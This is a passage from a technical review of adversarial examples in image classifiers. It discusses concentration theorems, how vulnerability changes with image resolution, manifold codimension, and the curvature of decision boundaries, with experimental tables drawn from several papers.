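Localisation alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, there is a classifier that fails on at most a fraction δ + γ of inputs when an attacker can move each input by up to ε. Roughly speaking, it assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k.

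They illustrate this with an example on the surface of a sphere. The points of one class surround a fixed point P, at distances distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the surface, and a flat cut through the sphere separates the two. A change of length 0.01 can take only 10% of the first class across the cut. In high dimension it can take almost none of the second class across, because nearly all of that class lies close to the equator if P is taken as a pole. The density of the first class rises to infinity at P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for that class.

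This example shows that high dimension alone does not make adversarial examples unavoidable. Finding out whether real images resemble it requires measurement.

### How localised photographs are

In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported how localised the classes were in three sets of images, which showed vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten AI generators. They drew a box around all the images of each class, with its sides along the class's principal components, the perpendicular directions that best capture how the images vary. They then computed λ = −ln(volume)/d. The geometric mean of the box's sides is e^(−λ), so a larger λ means a smaller box and a more localised class.

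| Images | λ at 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Seeds, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| AI generators, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For the seed photographs, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 as the resolution rises. At 96 × 96 (d = 27,648), the box for an average class has a volume of about 10^(−35,000). The box for the whole dataset is also tiny, so much of this localisation is common to all the seed photographs.

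These boxes make the cube theorem useless for photographs. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λd) must reach a density of at least e^(λd), so the theorem can guarantee at most

1 − e^(−d(πγ − λ))/(2π√(dγ))

For an MSE of 10⁻⁴, πγ is 0.0003, while λ is 2.91 for an average class of seeds at 96 × 96. The guaranteed lower bound on the probability is then one minus a number with almost 35,000 digits, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. The bound is only meaningful if γ exceeds roughly λ/π. Even with the 32 × 32 value of λ, 0.80, this requires an MSE of about 0.25, more than the 0.17 between two images of pure random noise.

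A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and each class of seeds has only 300 images for 27,648 dimensions. So Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 variants of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. In most directions, the width of the box may therefore reflect these operations rather than the variety of real seeds. The researchers describe the variants as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

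The number of images also stays near 30,000 while d rises from 3,072 to 27,648. When the number of images is close to d, principal component analysis underestimates the width of the narrowest directions. For independent Gaussian samples, this would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 × 96 and almost nothing at 32 × 32, which could explain part of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91 but not most of it. Variants of the same photograph are not independent samples, however, so the actual effect may differ.

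On the other hand, a box tends to overstate the volume a class occupies, because the box's corners are mostly empty. The exact values of λ are uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the cube theorem to apply at an MSE of 10⁻⁴.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier, a test they consider generally intractable for real images. Their attacks got easier, measured by MSE, as resolution rose, despite the stronger localisation.

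### Measuring concentration directly

Localisation undermines the cube theorem, but the error-region theorem may still apply. The concentric spheres have zero volume in 500-dimensional space, so the data are as localised as possible, yet any classifier with a 1% error rate on the inner sphere still has errors close to most points. This is because the error-region theorem depends on how the data are spread relative to one another, regardless of how much of the cube they fill.

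For Gaussian data, the spread that matters is s, the standard deviation in the direction where the data vary most. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, showed that the region whose probability grows most slowly under ℓ2 expansion is everything on one side of a flat cut perpendicular to that direction. If such a region has a probability of 1%, expanding it by 2.3s raises its probability to 50%, in any dimension.

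If the variance is equal in all 150,528 directions, 2.3s is only 0.6% of an input's typical distance from the mean. If a single direction accounts for a tenth of the total variance, 2.3s in that direction is 74% of that distance, however large d is. High dimension therefore brings errors close only if the variance is spread over many directions.

Images of handwritten digits vary mostly along a few directions. Gilmer and colleagues set a threshold along a leading principal component of MNIST to define a region containing 1% of the images. The average distance from an image to this region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. They also set a threshold along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, which gave a region containing 0.01% of the images at an average distance of 0.084. Errors can therefore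 be both rare and very close to most images if they lie in directions in which the images hardly vary.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this kind of check into a general method. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images and gains as few as possible when expanded by the perturbation budget. For ℓ∞ they used everything outside a collection of boxes around dense clusters of images, and for ℓ2 a collection of balls. A classifier whose errors filled such a region would have the region's share as its ordinary error rate, and the expanded region's share as its error rate under attack. They compared the results with published networks trained or designed for robustness:

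| Images and budget | Errors in the region found | After expansion | Network's ordinary errors | Network's errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 of 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST with the ℓ∞ budget, the network was already close to the best region the search found. In the other two cases, concentration does not explain a large part of the network's vulnerability. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a lower ordinary error rate, the search found a region that grew only from 5.94% to 18.13% at a budget of 8/255.

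Prescott and colleagues found that even those figures were too pessimistic. They searched over half-spaces instead of boxes, which raised the estimate of the highest accuracy that concentration allows under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. They concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on these image sets.

Neither group built a classifier that makes its errors in such a region, and it may be impossible to train one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the search ignores labels, whereas the best networks' errors tend to fall on images with uncertain labels. Limiting the search to regions of such images can only increase the smallest possible expansion, so the real limits on robustness may be stricter than these estimates.

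The images in these experiments are also small. Still, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, takes the similar view that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Reaching a chosen label

The theorems so far concern untargeted searches. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted searches. They assume that the classifier gives every label at least a share V₀ of the cube's volume, and that V₀ does not shrink as d grows.

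The proof expands the target region twice, as in the error-region argument. An expansion of ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is enough to bring the region to half of the cube, and a further expansion of ε reaches nearly all the rest. If the smallest region has a volume of 0.1, ε₀ is about 0.86 in any dimension. The untargeted distance ε for a given MSE grows as √d, so the extra 0.86 matters less and less. For an untargeted MSE of 10⁻⁴:

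| Image size | d | Untargeted distance ε | Targeted distance ε + ε₀ | Ratio in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.11 | 1.96 | 3.1 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 6.93 | 7.78 | 1.3 |

(The paper's final formula has an extra factor of 2, which would make the ratios 6.5 and 1.6, but the derivation doesn't need it.) These ratios compare distortions that are sufficient according to the theory, and an actual attack may need less in either case.

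The premise about volumes is doubtful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give every class a non-negligible part of the cube, and that the average share among m classes is 1/m. But accuracy depends only on the labels of real images, which by their own measurements occupy almost none of the cube. A 15-class seed classifier could label every real photograph correctly and label everything that looks like static "pumpkin". The other fourteen classes would then share a minute part of the cube, even though the average share would still be 1/15.

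If a label's region has a volume of e^(−λd), the extra distance ε₀ becomes √(λd/π), which grows as fast as ε and so no longer becomes negligible beside it as the dimension rises. The spherical example of Pal and colleagues also has an extra distance that persists. In any high dimension, every point of the small class is within 0.1 of the boundary between the classes, but a typical point of the large class must move about 1.5 to reach the small one.

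One could estimate the volumes for a trained network by giving it uniformly random images and counting the labels it assigns. Even if every label had a reasonable share, the targeted theorem would still require U to stay bounded, so it gives no guarantee for classes as localised as these photographs.

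## What happens to real images when resolution is raised

The theorems guarantee nothing about photographs, so only experiments can show whether raising the resolution makes them easier to attack. MNIST and ImageNet pictures differ in content as well as size, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking the same originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Their three image sets contain 4,500 photographs of seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 pictures from the ten AI generators.

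The researchers trained four classifiers at each size. Three are convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth is a small network trained on the output of CLIP, an image encoder that they left unchanged. They made four versions of each classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that clean the input before classifying it, by JPEG compression or by denoising. That makes 192 networks across the three image sets.

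The attack follows the gradient in small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. For the most robust network at each size, the table gives the MSE that was enough to change the labels of 90% of the correctly classified images.

| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 15-fold |
| Food | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 5.6-fold |
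| AI generators | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 23-fold |

(MSE in units of 10⁻⁵, for values between 0 and 1.)

The required MSE also fell for the less robust networks. On the food images, it fell with every increase in image size for all 16 combinations of classifier and defence. On the images from the generator, there were two small exceptions, but all 16 combinations required a smaller MSE at 400 pixels than at 64.

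The exact factors are less reliable. Much of the 15-fold fall on seeds comes from a single EfficientNet, which needed an MSE of 66.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 64 pixels, while no other network at that resolution needed more than 24.2 × 10⁻⁵. From 128 to 400 pixels, the fall on seeds is only 2.3-fold.

Adversarial training produced the most robust network in every case except the generator pictures at 400 pixels, but robustness still fell as resolution rose. On food, adversarial training raised the MSE that ResNet-50 could withstand 23-fold at 64 pixels and 33-fold at 400. Between those sizes, that MSE fell 5.6-fold after adversarial training and 7.9-fold after ordinary training. On the generator pictures, the benefit shrank as resolution rose, from 9.5-fold at 64 pixels to 2.6-fold at 400 for MobileNet.

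### The same result in ℓ2 length

Between 64 and 400 pixels d grows 39-fold, so the ℓ2 length of the change grows unless the MSE falls by more than that. For the most robust food network the length grew at every step:

| Image size | d | MSE | ℓ2 length | Root-mean-square change, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.97 | 4.5 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.71 | 3.1 |
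| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.12 | 2.4 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.22 | 1.9 |

The length of a typical image grows 6.25-fold over the same range, so the change shrinks to less than half its former share of that length. The attack therefore gets easier relative to the image's length but harder in absolute terms, since an attacker limited to an ℓ2 change of 2 could relabel 90% of the pictures at 64 pixels but fewer at 400. The experiment does not show that the search takes less computation or that the attacker can leave more pixels unchanged.

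The ℓ2 length grew for all 16 food combinations. On the generator pictures it grew for eight, stayed the same for one and shrank for seven, which means the attack got easier in both units for those seven. For example, the ℓ2 length of the change that ResNet-50 with ordinary training could withstand fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

The best unit depends on what the budget represents. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue for fixing the ratio between the length of the image and the length of the change, which is equivalent to fixing the MSE because an image's length grows as √d. They think the eye responds to this ratio, but note that it also responds to how fine a pattern is, and a pattern at 400 pixels can be much finer than one at 64. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, point out that a fixed ℓ2 budget allows less change per value as d grows, while a budget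 that grows as √d lets the attacker alter single pixels more, or alter more pixels to the maximum.

The two accounts of linear classifiers predict that the MSE should fall 39-fold if the weights are unrelated to the image, and not at all if they match a pattern that runs through it. For the food networks, the MSE fell between 5-fold and 28-fold, which is within this range. On the generator pictures, the MSE for ResNet-50 with ordinary training fell 132-fold, more than either account predicts. This may be because a network tells generators apart by faint, fine traces that shrinking removes, so the networks for different sizes may rely on different evidence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suggest that dimension matters more when a task depends on weak cues.

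Many of the changes at 400 pixels are also too small for an ordinary image file to store. Such a file has 256 brightness levels, and moving every value by half a level gives an MSE of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. Of the 32 networks for food and generator pictures, 30 needed a larger change than this at 64 pixels, but only two did at 400 pixels. Rounding would erase much of a change below this size, so an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file would need to find a coarser change.

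### The extra cost of a chosen label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated the attack for every target class. No pair of original and target class proved out of reach, but targeted attacks always needed a larger MSE. The table shows how many times larger:

| Images | Average target, 64 × 64 | Average target, 400 × 400 | Hardest target, 64 × 64 | Hardest target, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
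| Seeds | 3.8 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Food | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| AI generators | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The ratio narrowed on seeds and food, as their theorem for targeted searches predicts. They attribute the exception, the generator pictures, to numerical noise, because the changes to those pictures are tiny at 400 pixels. But the most robust network for those pictures also changes, from an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels to CLIP with JPEG compression at 400, and that could shift the ratio too.

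The results agree less closely with the theorem when distance is measured in ℓ2. The theorem allows for an extra distance that stays fixed as d grows, but on food this distance rose from 1.7 to 3.2 for an average target. On seeds it showed no steady trend.

### More pixels without more detail

A larger version of a photograph has more pixels and also shows more detail, but some earlier experiments added only pixels. Shafahi and colleagues trained classifiers on their block-copied digits at 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side. With ordinary training, classifiers for the larger digits were far easier to fool. With adversarial training, the ℓ2 length of the perturbations that the classifiers could withstand doubled each time the side doubled, so the MSE stayed the same. Their theorem about copied pixels implies the same scaling for the best possible classifier. They concluded that the ordinary classifiers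 were weaker on larger digits because of the training, not the images.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar result when they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels to 64, 128 and 256. Adversarially trained networks with the same accuracy were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes. The attack was very weak, changing each pixel value by at most a fifth of a brightness step, so the result may not hold for stronger attacks.

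Extra pixels help an attacker partly by providing more values to change. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) isolates this effect in networks that take 384 × 384 pixel inputs and judge whether a picture comes from a familiar dataset. The attack altered CIFAR pictures either at their original 32 × 32 pixels, before enlargement, or directly at 384 × 384. The network and picture stayed the same, but the attacker controlled 3,072 values in the first case and 442,368 in the second. Attacks of a given strength were less effective at the smaller size. This result is nearly guaranteed when the limit is on the change per value, because an attacker at 384 × 384 can copy any smooth change that enlargement produces and can also make finer ones.

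### More detail

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the extra detail in larger images helps the classifier, even if the extra pixels help the attacker. They used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes, at 256 × 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. Networks with ordinary training were again more vulnerable on larger images, but adversarial training reached a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than at smaller sizes. Shrinking the input is therefore a poor defence if the alternative is adversarial training at full size.

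Singh and colleagues found that a higher resolution can even raise accuracy under attack. They adversarially trained networks on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels and then tested them at other sizes without retraining. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, every network did best at 256 or 288 pixels. This surprised them, because the same ℓ∞ budget gives an attacker more power when there are more values to change. For one of their strongest networks, a large ConvNeXt, the figures were:

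| Test size | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at 4/255 | Correct images that survive 4/255 | Correct images that survive 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 72% | 40% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 74% | 40% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 75% | 40% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 74% | 38% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 73% | 36% |

The last two columns divide the accuracy under attack by the accuracy without one. This is closer to what Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured, because their attack counts only images that the network first classified correctly. By this measure, most of the gain comes from better ordinary accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found something similar at very small budgets, where networks for larger images could classify more images correctly because they started from a higher accuracy.

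Even so, the share of images that survives perturbations of 4/255 barely changes between 224 and 320 pixels, although d doubles. Singh and colleagues' networks with a convolutional first stage also stayed about equally robust at much higher resolutions, with an ℓ2 budget that grew as √d. This is evidence against a general rule that more pixels mean less robustness at a fixed MSE. However, it covers a narrower range of sizes than the 2026 test. It also cannot show the effect of training at each size, because the weights never changed.

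In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) removed detail from images by compressing them, without changing the number of pixels. On CIFAR-100, a one-step attack with a budget of 0.03 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4%, and to 8.5% when they compressed the images as JPEGs before attacking. Vulnerability can therefore change a lot while d stays fixed. However, they did not retrain the networks on compressed images, so some of the extra loss may come from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing detail.

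### Networks and attacks that suit one size

A convolutional network processes an image through small windows, often 3 × 3 pixels. A window that size spans about a twentieth of the width of a 64-pixel image but less than a hundredth of a 400-pixel one, so in the same architecture each window covers less of the scene at higher resolution. In the CIFAR-10 test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected for this by spreading the windows out by factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so that they covered the same part of the image at every resolution. Pre-training is a further complication, because ImageNet networks usually learn from 224 × 224 crops and fine-tuning then has to adapt them to 64 or 400 pixels, with only 3,600 training images in the case of the seeds.

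Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized three sets of small images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which shows house numbers) and trained a network at each size. Under most attacks, robustness first rose with image size and then fell. They suspect that the networks overfitted at the smallest sizes, where ordinary accuracy was also lower. Carlini and Wagner's attack was the exception, with no early rise. The 2026 test starts at 64 pixels, larger than the original images in any of these sets, so it may miss the early rise.

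The CLIP classifiers show most clearly that d is not the only thing that varies. They resize every picture to 224 × 224 before encoding it, so the encoder always receives 150,528 values. Yet on food, the MSE needed against the version with ordinary training fell 6.5-fold between 64 and 400 pixels. The encoder's input dimension cannot explain any of this fall. The attacker's growing freedom could account for some of it up to 224 pixels, but the MSE also fell 1.8-fold from 256 to 400 pixels, where the picture already has more pixels than the encoder takes in.

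Every MSE in the 2026 test is an upper limit on the smallest change that works. The trend across image sizes would be misleading if the attack came closer to the true minimum at some sizes than at others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size to keep the changes small in the untargeted attacks but fixed it at 0.01 in the targeted ones, so the ratios between targeted and untargeted MSEs partly reflect how the step size was chosen.

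The adversarial training used at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step has an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this attack, training never included changes with an ℓ2 length above 2. A change of length 2 has an MSE of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels but only 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 400. Part of the decline among adversarially trained networks may therefore be due to training on smaller changes per input value at higher resolutions, but this cannot explain the decline among the other networks.

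*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) shows that the effect of resolution can depend on the attack. It tests how well a detector spots attacked images at 32, 64 and 128 pixels. The detector improved as the images grew for attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, but size made no difference for DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

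Comparisons across datasets don't isolate the effect of image size. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) ran 59 black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and on part of ImageNet, whose images are larger, but the two datasets also differ in subject matter and number of classes. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) used only ImageNet, with images of 56, 112 and 224 pixels, and reports that larger ones may be easier to attack.

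There is less evidence for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) varied the input resolution of the image encoder under budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes the result of that work as showing that higher resolution did not make the models more robust.

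To separate the effect of more pixels from the effect of more detail, researchers could enlarge the 64-pixel food photographs to 400 pixels and train new networks on them. These networks would have the same d as the existing 400-pixel ones, but their images would have no more detail than the 64-pixel photographs. The extra pixels would be the cause if the new networks were as easy to attack as the existing 400-pixel ones, and the extra detail would be the cause if they could withstand the same MSE as the 64-pixel networks.

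## Input dimension, data dimension and the shape of decision regions

Enlarging a photograph by copying its pixels raises the input dimension d, but it adds no new way for photographs to differ from one another. Researchers who blame "dimension" for adversarial examples may mean d, or they may mean one of three other quantities:

- the dimension of the data manifold, k, which is the number of independent ways in which real inputs vary;
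- the dimension of a decision region, which is the number of independent ways in which an input can vary while keeping its label;
- the number of adversarial directions, which is how many mutually perpendicular changes of a given length take one particular input across the decision boundary.

Suppose each input is three numbers, all real inputs lie on a horizontal circle, and the decision boundary is a vertical wall through the circle's centre. Then the input dimension d is 3 and the data dimension k is 1. Each decision region is a solid half of the space, so its dimension is 3. The number of adversarial directions depends on how large a change is allowed. If a flat boundary is a distance m away, at most (ε/m)² mutually perpendicular changes of length ε can reach it. That allows one direction when ε equals m, and three when ε is about 1.73 times m.

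### Estimating a dimension from samples

The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance of a set of samples is spread over directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, it equals (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2. The circle has equal variance along two directions, so its participation ratio is 2, even though a point on it can only move forwards or backwards.

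The nearest-neighbour ratio comes closer to counting those movements. It is the distance from a sample to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the samples fill a k-dimensional surface evenly, the share of ratios above r is r⁻ᵏ. The median ratio is therefore 2 on the circle, where k = 1, and about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Fitting k to the observed ratios gives about 1 for the circle. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with k, and with too few samples the estimate is too low.

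*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) applied both estimators to the photographs in each CIFAR-10 class, where d is 3,072. The participation ratio was about 10 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 20. For ImageNet classes the participation ratio was about 20, although d is 49 times larger.

### Room to leave the data manifold

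Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that vulnerability depends on the codimension, d − k, where d is the input dimension and k is the dimension of the data manifold. To withstand every change of length up to ε, a classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. That region has d dimensions even if the manifold has only two, but all the training data lie on the manifold.

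Adversarial training corrects the classifier inside a ball of radius ε around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of training points, these balls fill a vanishing share of the tube of points within ε of the data manifold as the codimension (the input dimension minus the manifold's dimension) grows. One of their datasets, PLANES, consists of two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. With 450 training points, balls of radius 1 cover both squares, but by the paper's formula they fill at most 3.5% of the tube of radius 1 at a codimension of 100, and 0.7% at 500. In high dimension almost all of the tube's volume is near its outer surface, which each ball touches only directly above its centre.

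The theorem does not establish whether a network is wrong in the uncovered part. In the paper's experiments, adversarially trained networks became easier to attack on PLANES as the codimension rose. So did ordinary networks on CIRCLES, a dataset of two concentric circles in a plane, with every additional coordinate set to zero. One likely reason is that first-layer weights on coordinates that are always zero get no gradient in training, so their random starting values tend to persist, as do the random differences between the weights on copied pixels.

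Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each attack on CIRCLES and the normal space, which contains all directions perpendicular to the circle at that point. The last column gives the share that random directions would achieve:

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
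| 500 | 93% | almost 100% |

At high codimension, nearly every direction is close to the normal space, so the angle is informative only in the first two rows. Even there, the normal space includes the direction towards the other circle, which any good classifier must be sensitive to. A small angle therefore doesn't show that the attack left the plane of the data.

The best objection to codimension as a cause comes from the same experiments, in which a nearest-neighbour classifier stayed almost perfectly accurate on the attacked points at every codimension. This classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Moving an input out of the plane of the circles adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest one stays the closest. High codimension gives an attacker more directions to move in, but these help only if the classifier responds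 to movement in them.

High codimension isn't necessary for adversarial examples either. The concentric spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied have a codimension of 1, and their search found errors on the spheres themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that those spheres were undersampled, whereas their own networks had adversarial examples even when they classified the manifold perfectly. Their datasets are very simple, though. According to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, most formal results on data and robustness also rely on very simple datasets.

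### Tilted boundaries

A trained classifier can respond to directions in which the data hardly vary because, as Tanay and Griffin showed for linear classifiers, doing so barely reduces accuracy. If the data have variance 1 along one direction and 0.000001 along another, tilting the boundary's weight vector from 9° to 81° away from the first direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the points. But the distance from a typical point to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of this angle, so it falls more than sixfold. At 89°, the distance would be 57 times shorter than at 9°, and 1.8% of the labels would have changed.

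They measure the harm by the deviation angle, which is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the averages of the two classes. When the angle is zero, the shortest path across the boundary runs in the direction from one class average to the other, so the altered image starts to resemble the other class. When the angle is close to 90°, a tiny change that resembles neither class is enough to cross the boundary.

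In their experiments with linear support vector machines, the angle depended on regularisation, the penalty on large weights during training. Strong regularisation brought the classifier close to the line between the averages, while very weak regularisation let it overfit the training data by tilting along directions of low variance. Gilmer and colleagues also set the threshold along a low-variance direction to produce rare but nearby errors on handwritten digits.

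The account's main weakness is that its mathematics covers only linear classifiers. It shows that a decision boundary can tilt with little loss of accuracy, but not that deep networks learn such a tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. As support, it reports that adversarial examples lie closer to the image manifold after training against stronger attacks.

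### Dimpled boundaries

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, suggest how training could produce nearby decision boundaries in nonlinear networks. In their account, the boundary first moves close to the whole image manifold, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The dimples can be shallow because the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the manifold, which also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a short step off the manifold.

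They could observe both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three dimensions. On CIFAR-10 they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the account predicts, but it was already small before training. The theorems on random networks predict a small initial distance without reference to a data manifold.

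To test the account on real images, Shamir and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. They used the reconstructions to approximate the image manifold. They divided the length of each attack by the length of its component along this manifold, and also ran attacks that could move only along it.

| Images | k | Ratio for random directions, √(d/k) | Attack length ÷ component along the manifold | Length of attack along the manifold ÷ unrestricted attack |
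|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Shamir and colleagues take the large ratios as support for their account, because the ratios mean that attacks run mostly off the manifold and that attacks along it have to be several times longer. But the third column applies to both measurements, because Fawzi and colleagues proved that an attack confined to a random k-dimensional subspace must also be about √(d/k) times longer than an unrestricted one. The results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are close to that figure, and on MNIST the attacks ran along the manifold more than random directions would. Since most directions lead off the manifold anyway, there is little sign that these networks are especially steep off it.

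The approximate manifold is also too far from the images to show where the boundary lies. CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.9 from their reconstructions in ℓ2 distance, and ImageNet images 38.8, while the unrestricted attacks were only about 0.3 and 0.15 long. (The reconstruction errors that the paper gives as MSE would imply distances of about 0.6 and 3.9, which are still longer than the attacks.)

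On CIFAR-10, the changes along the manifold turned an aeroplane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, while the changes off the manifold looked like faint noise around the object. On ImageNet, even the changes along the manifold were usually too small to see.

### Curved in a few directions

At each point, a smooth boundary in d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures, which describe how fast it bends along perpendicular directions. Along a direction with curvature κ, the boundary departs from its tangent plane by about κs²/2 at a distance s from the point. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that in deep networks with random weights, some of these curvatures grow exponentially with depth.

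The decision boundaries of trained networks are much flatter in most directions than in the remaining few. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the large majority of boundary curvatures near natural images were approximately zero in two convolutional networks. A few were clearly positive or negative, more often negative, and the most curved directions were similar across images.

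Those few directions matter for universal perturbations, which are single changes that alter the labels of many different images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) first modelled the boundary as flat near each image and assumed that the shortest paths to it all lie in one subspace. That subspace had too many dimensions for the model to explain how small universal perturbations can be, so the paper added curvature to the model.

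In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (November 2026) measured curvature more precisely, using a method that corrects errors in earlier estimates. They found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they examined on CIFAR-10. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more curved along adversarial directions than along random ones. Adversarial training made it flatter and moved it further from the images. The training method had a much larger effect than the architecture or the network's accuracy.

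### Counting adversarial directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues searched for many perpendicular changes that each fool a network. They looked for directions that all have a sizeable component along the gradient. On MNIST, the adversarial examples that worked on two separate fully connected networks formed a 25-dimensional space. By the (ε/m)² rule, even a flat boundary allows 25 such directions if each change is at least five times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary. The number of directions therefore depends on the allowed length of the changes as well as on the network.

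Paiton and colleagues instead looked for the shortest change that fools the network, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions, for 100 test images. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the shortest change would meet it at a right angle, and every perpendicular change would run parallel to it and never cross. Ten classes provide several boundaries around each image, which may partly explain why the later directions also reached one. For the ordinary network, the changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while for the adversarially trained one they became noticeable at around the twentieth.

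They also tested 100 random directions within each of these subspaces and usually found the boundary at similar distances, so the adversarial examples don't lie in isolated pockets. These figures leave out directions that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values. As few as 40% of the sampled directions remained for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one, so the true distances may vary more than reported.

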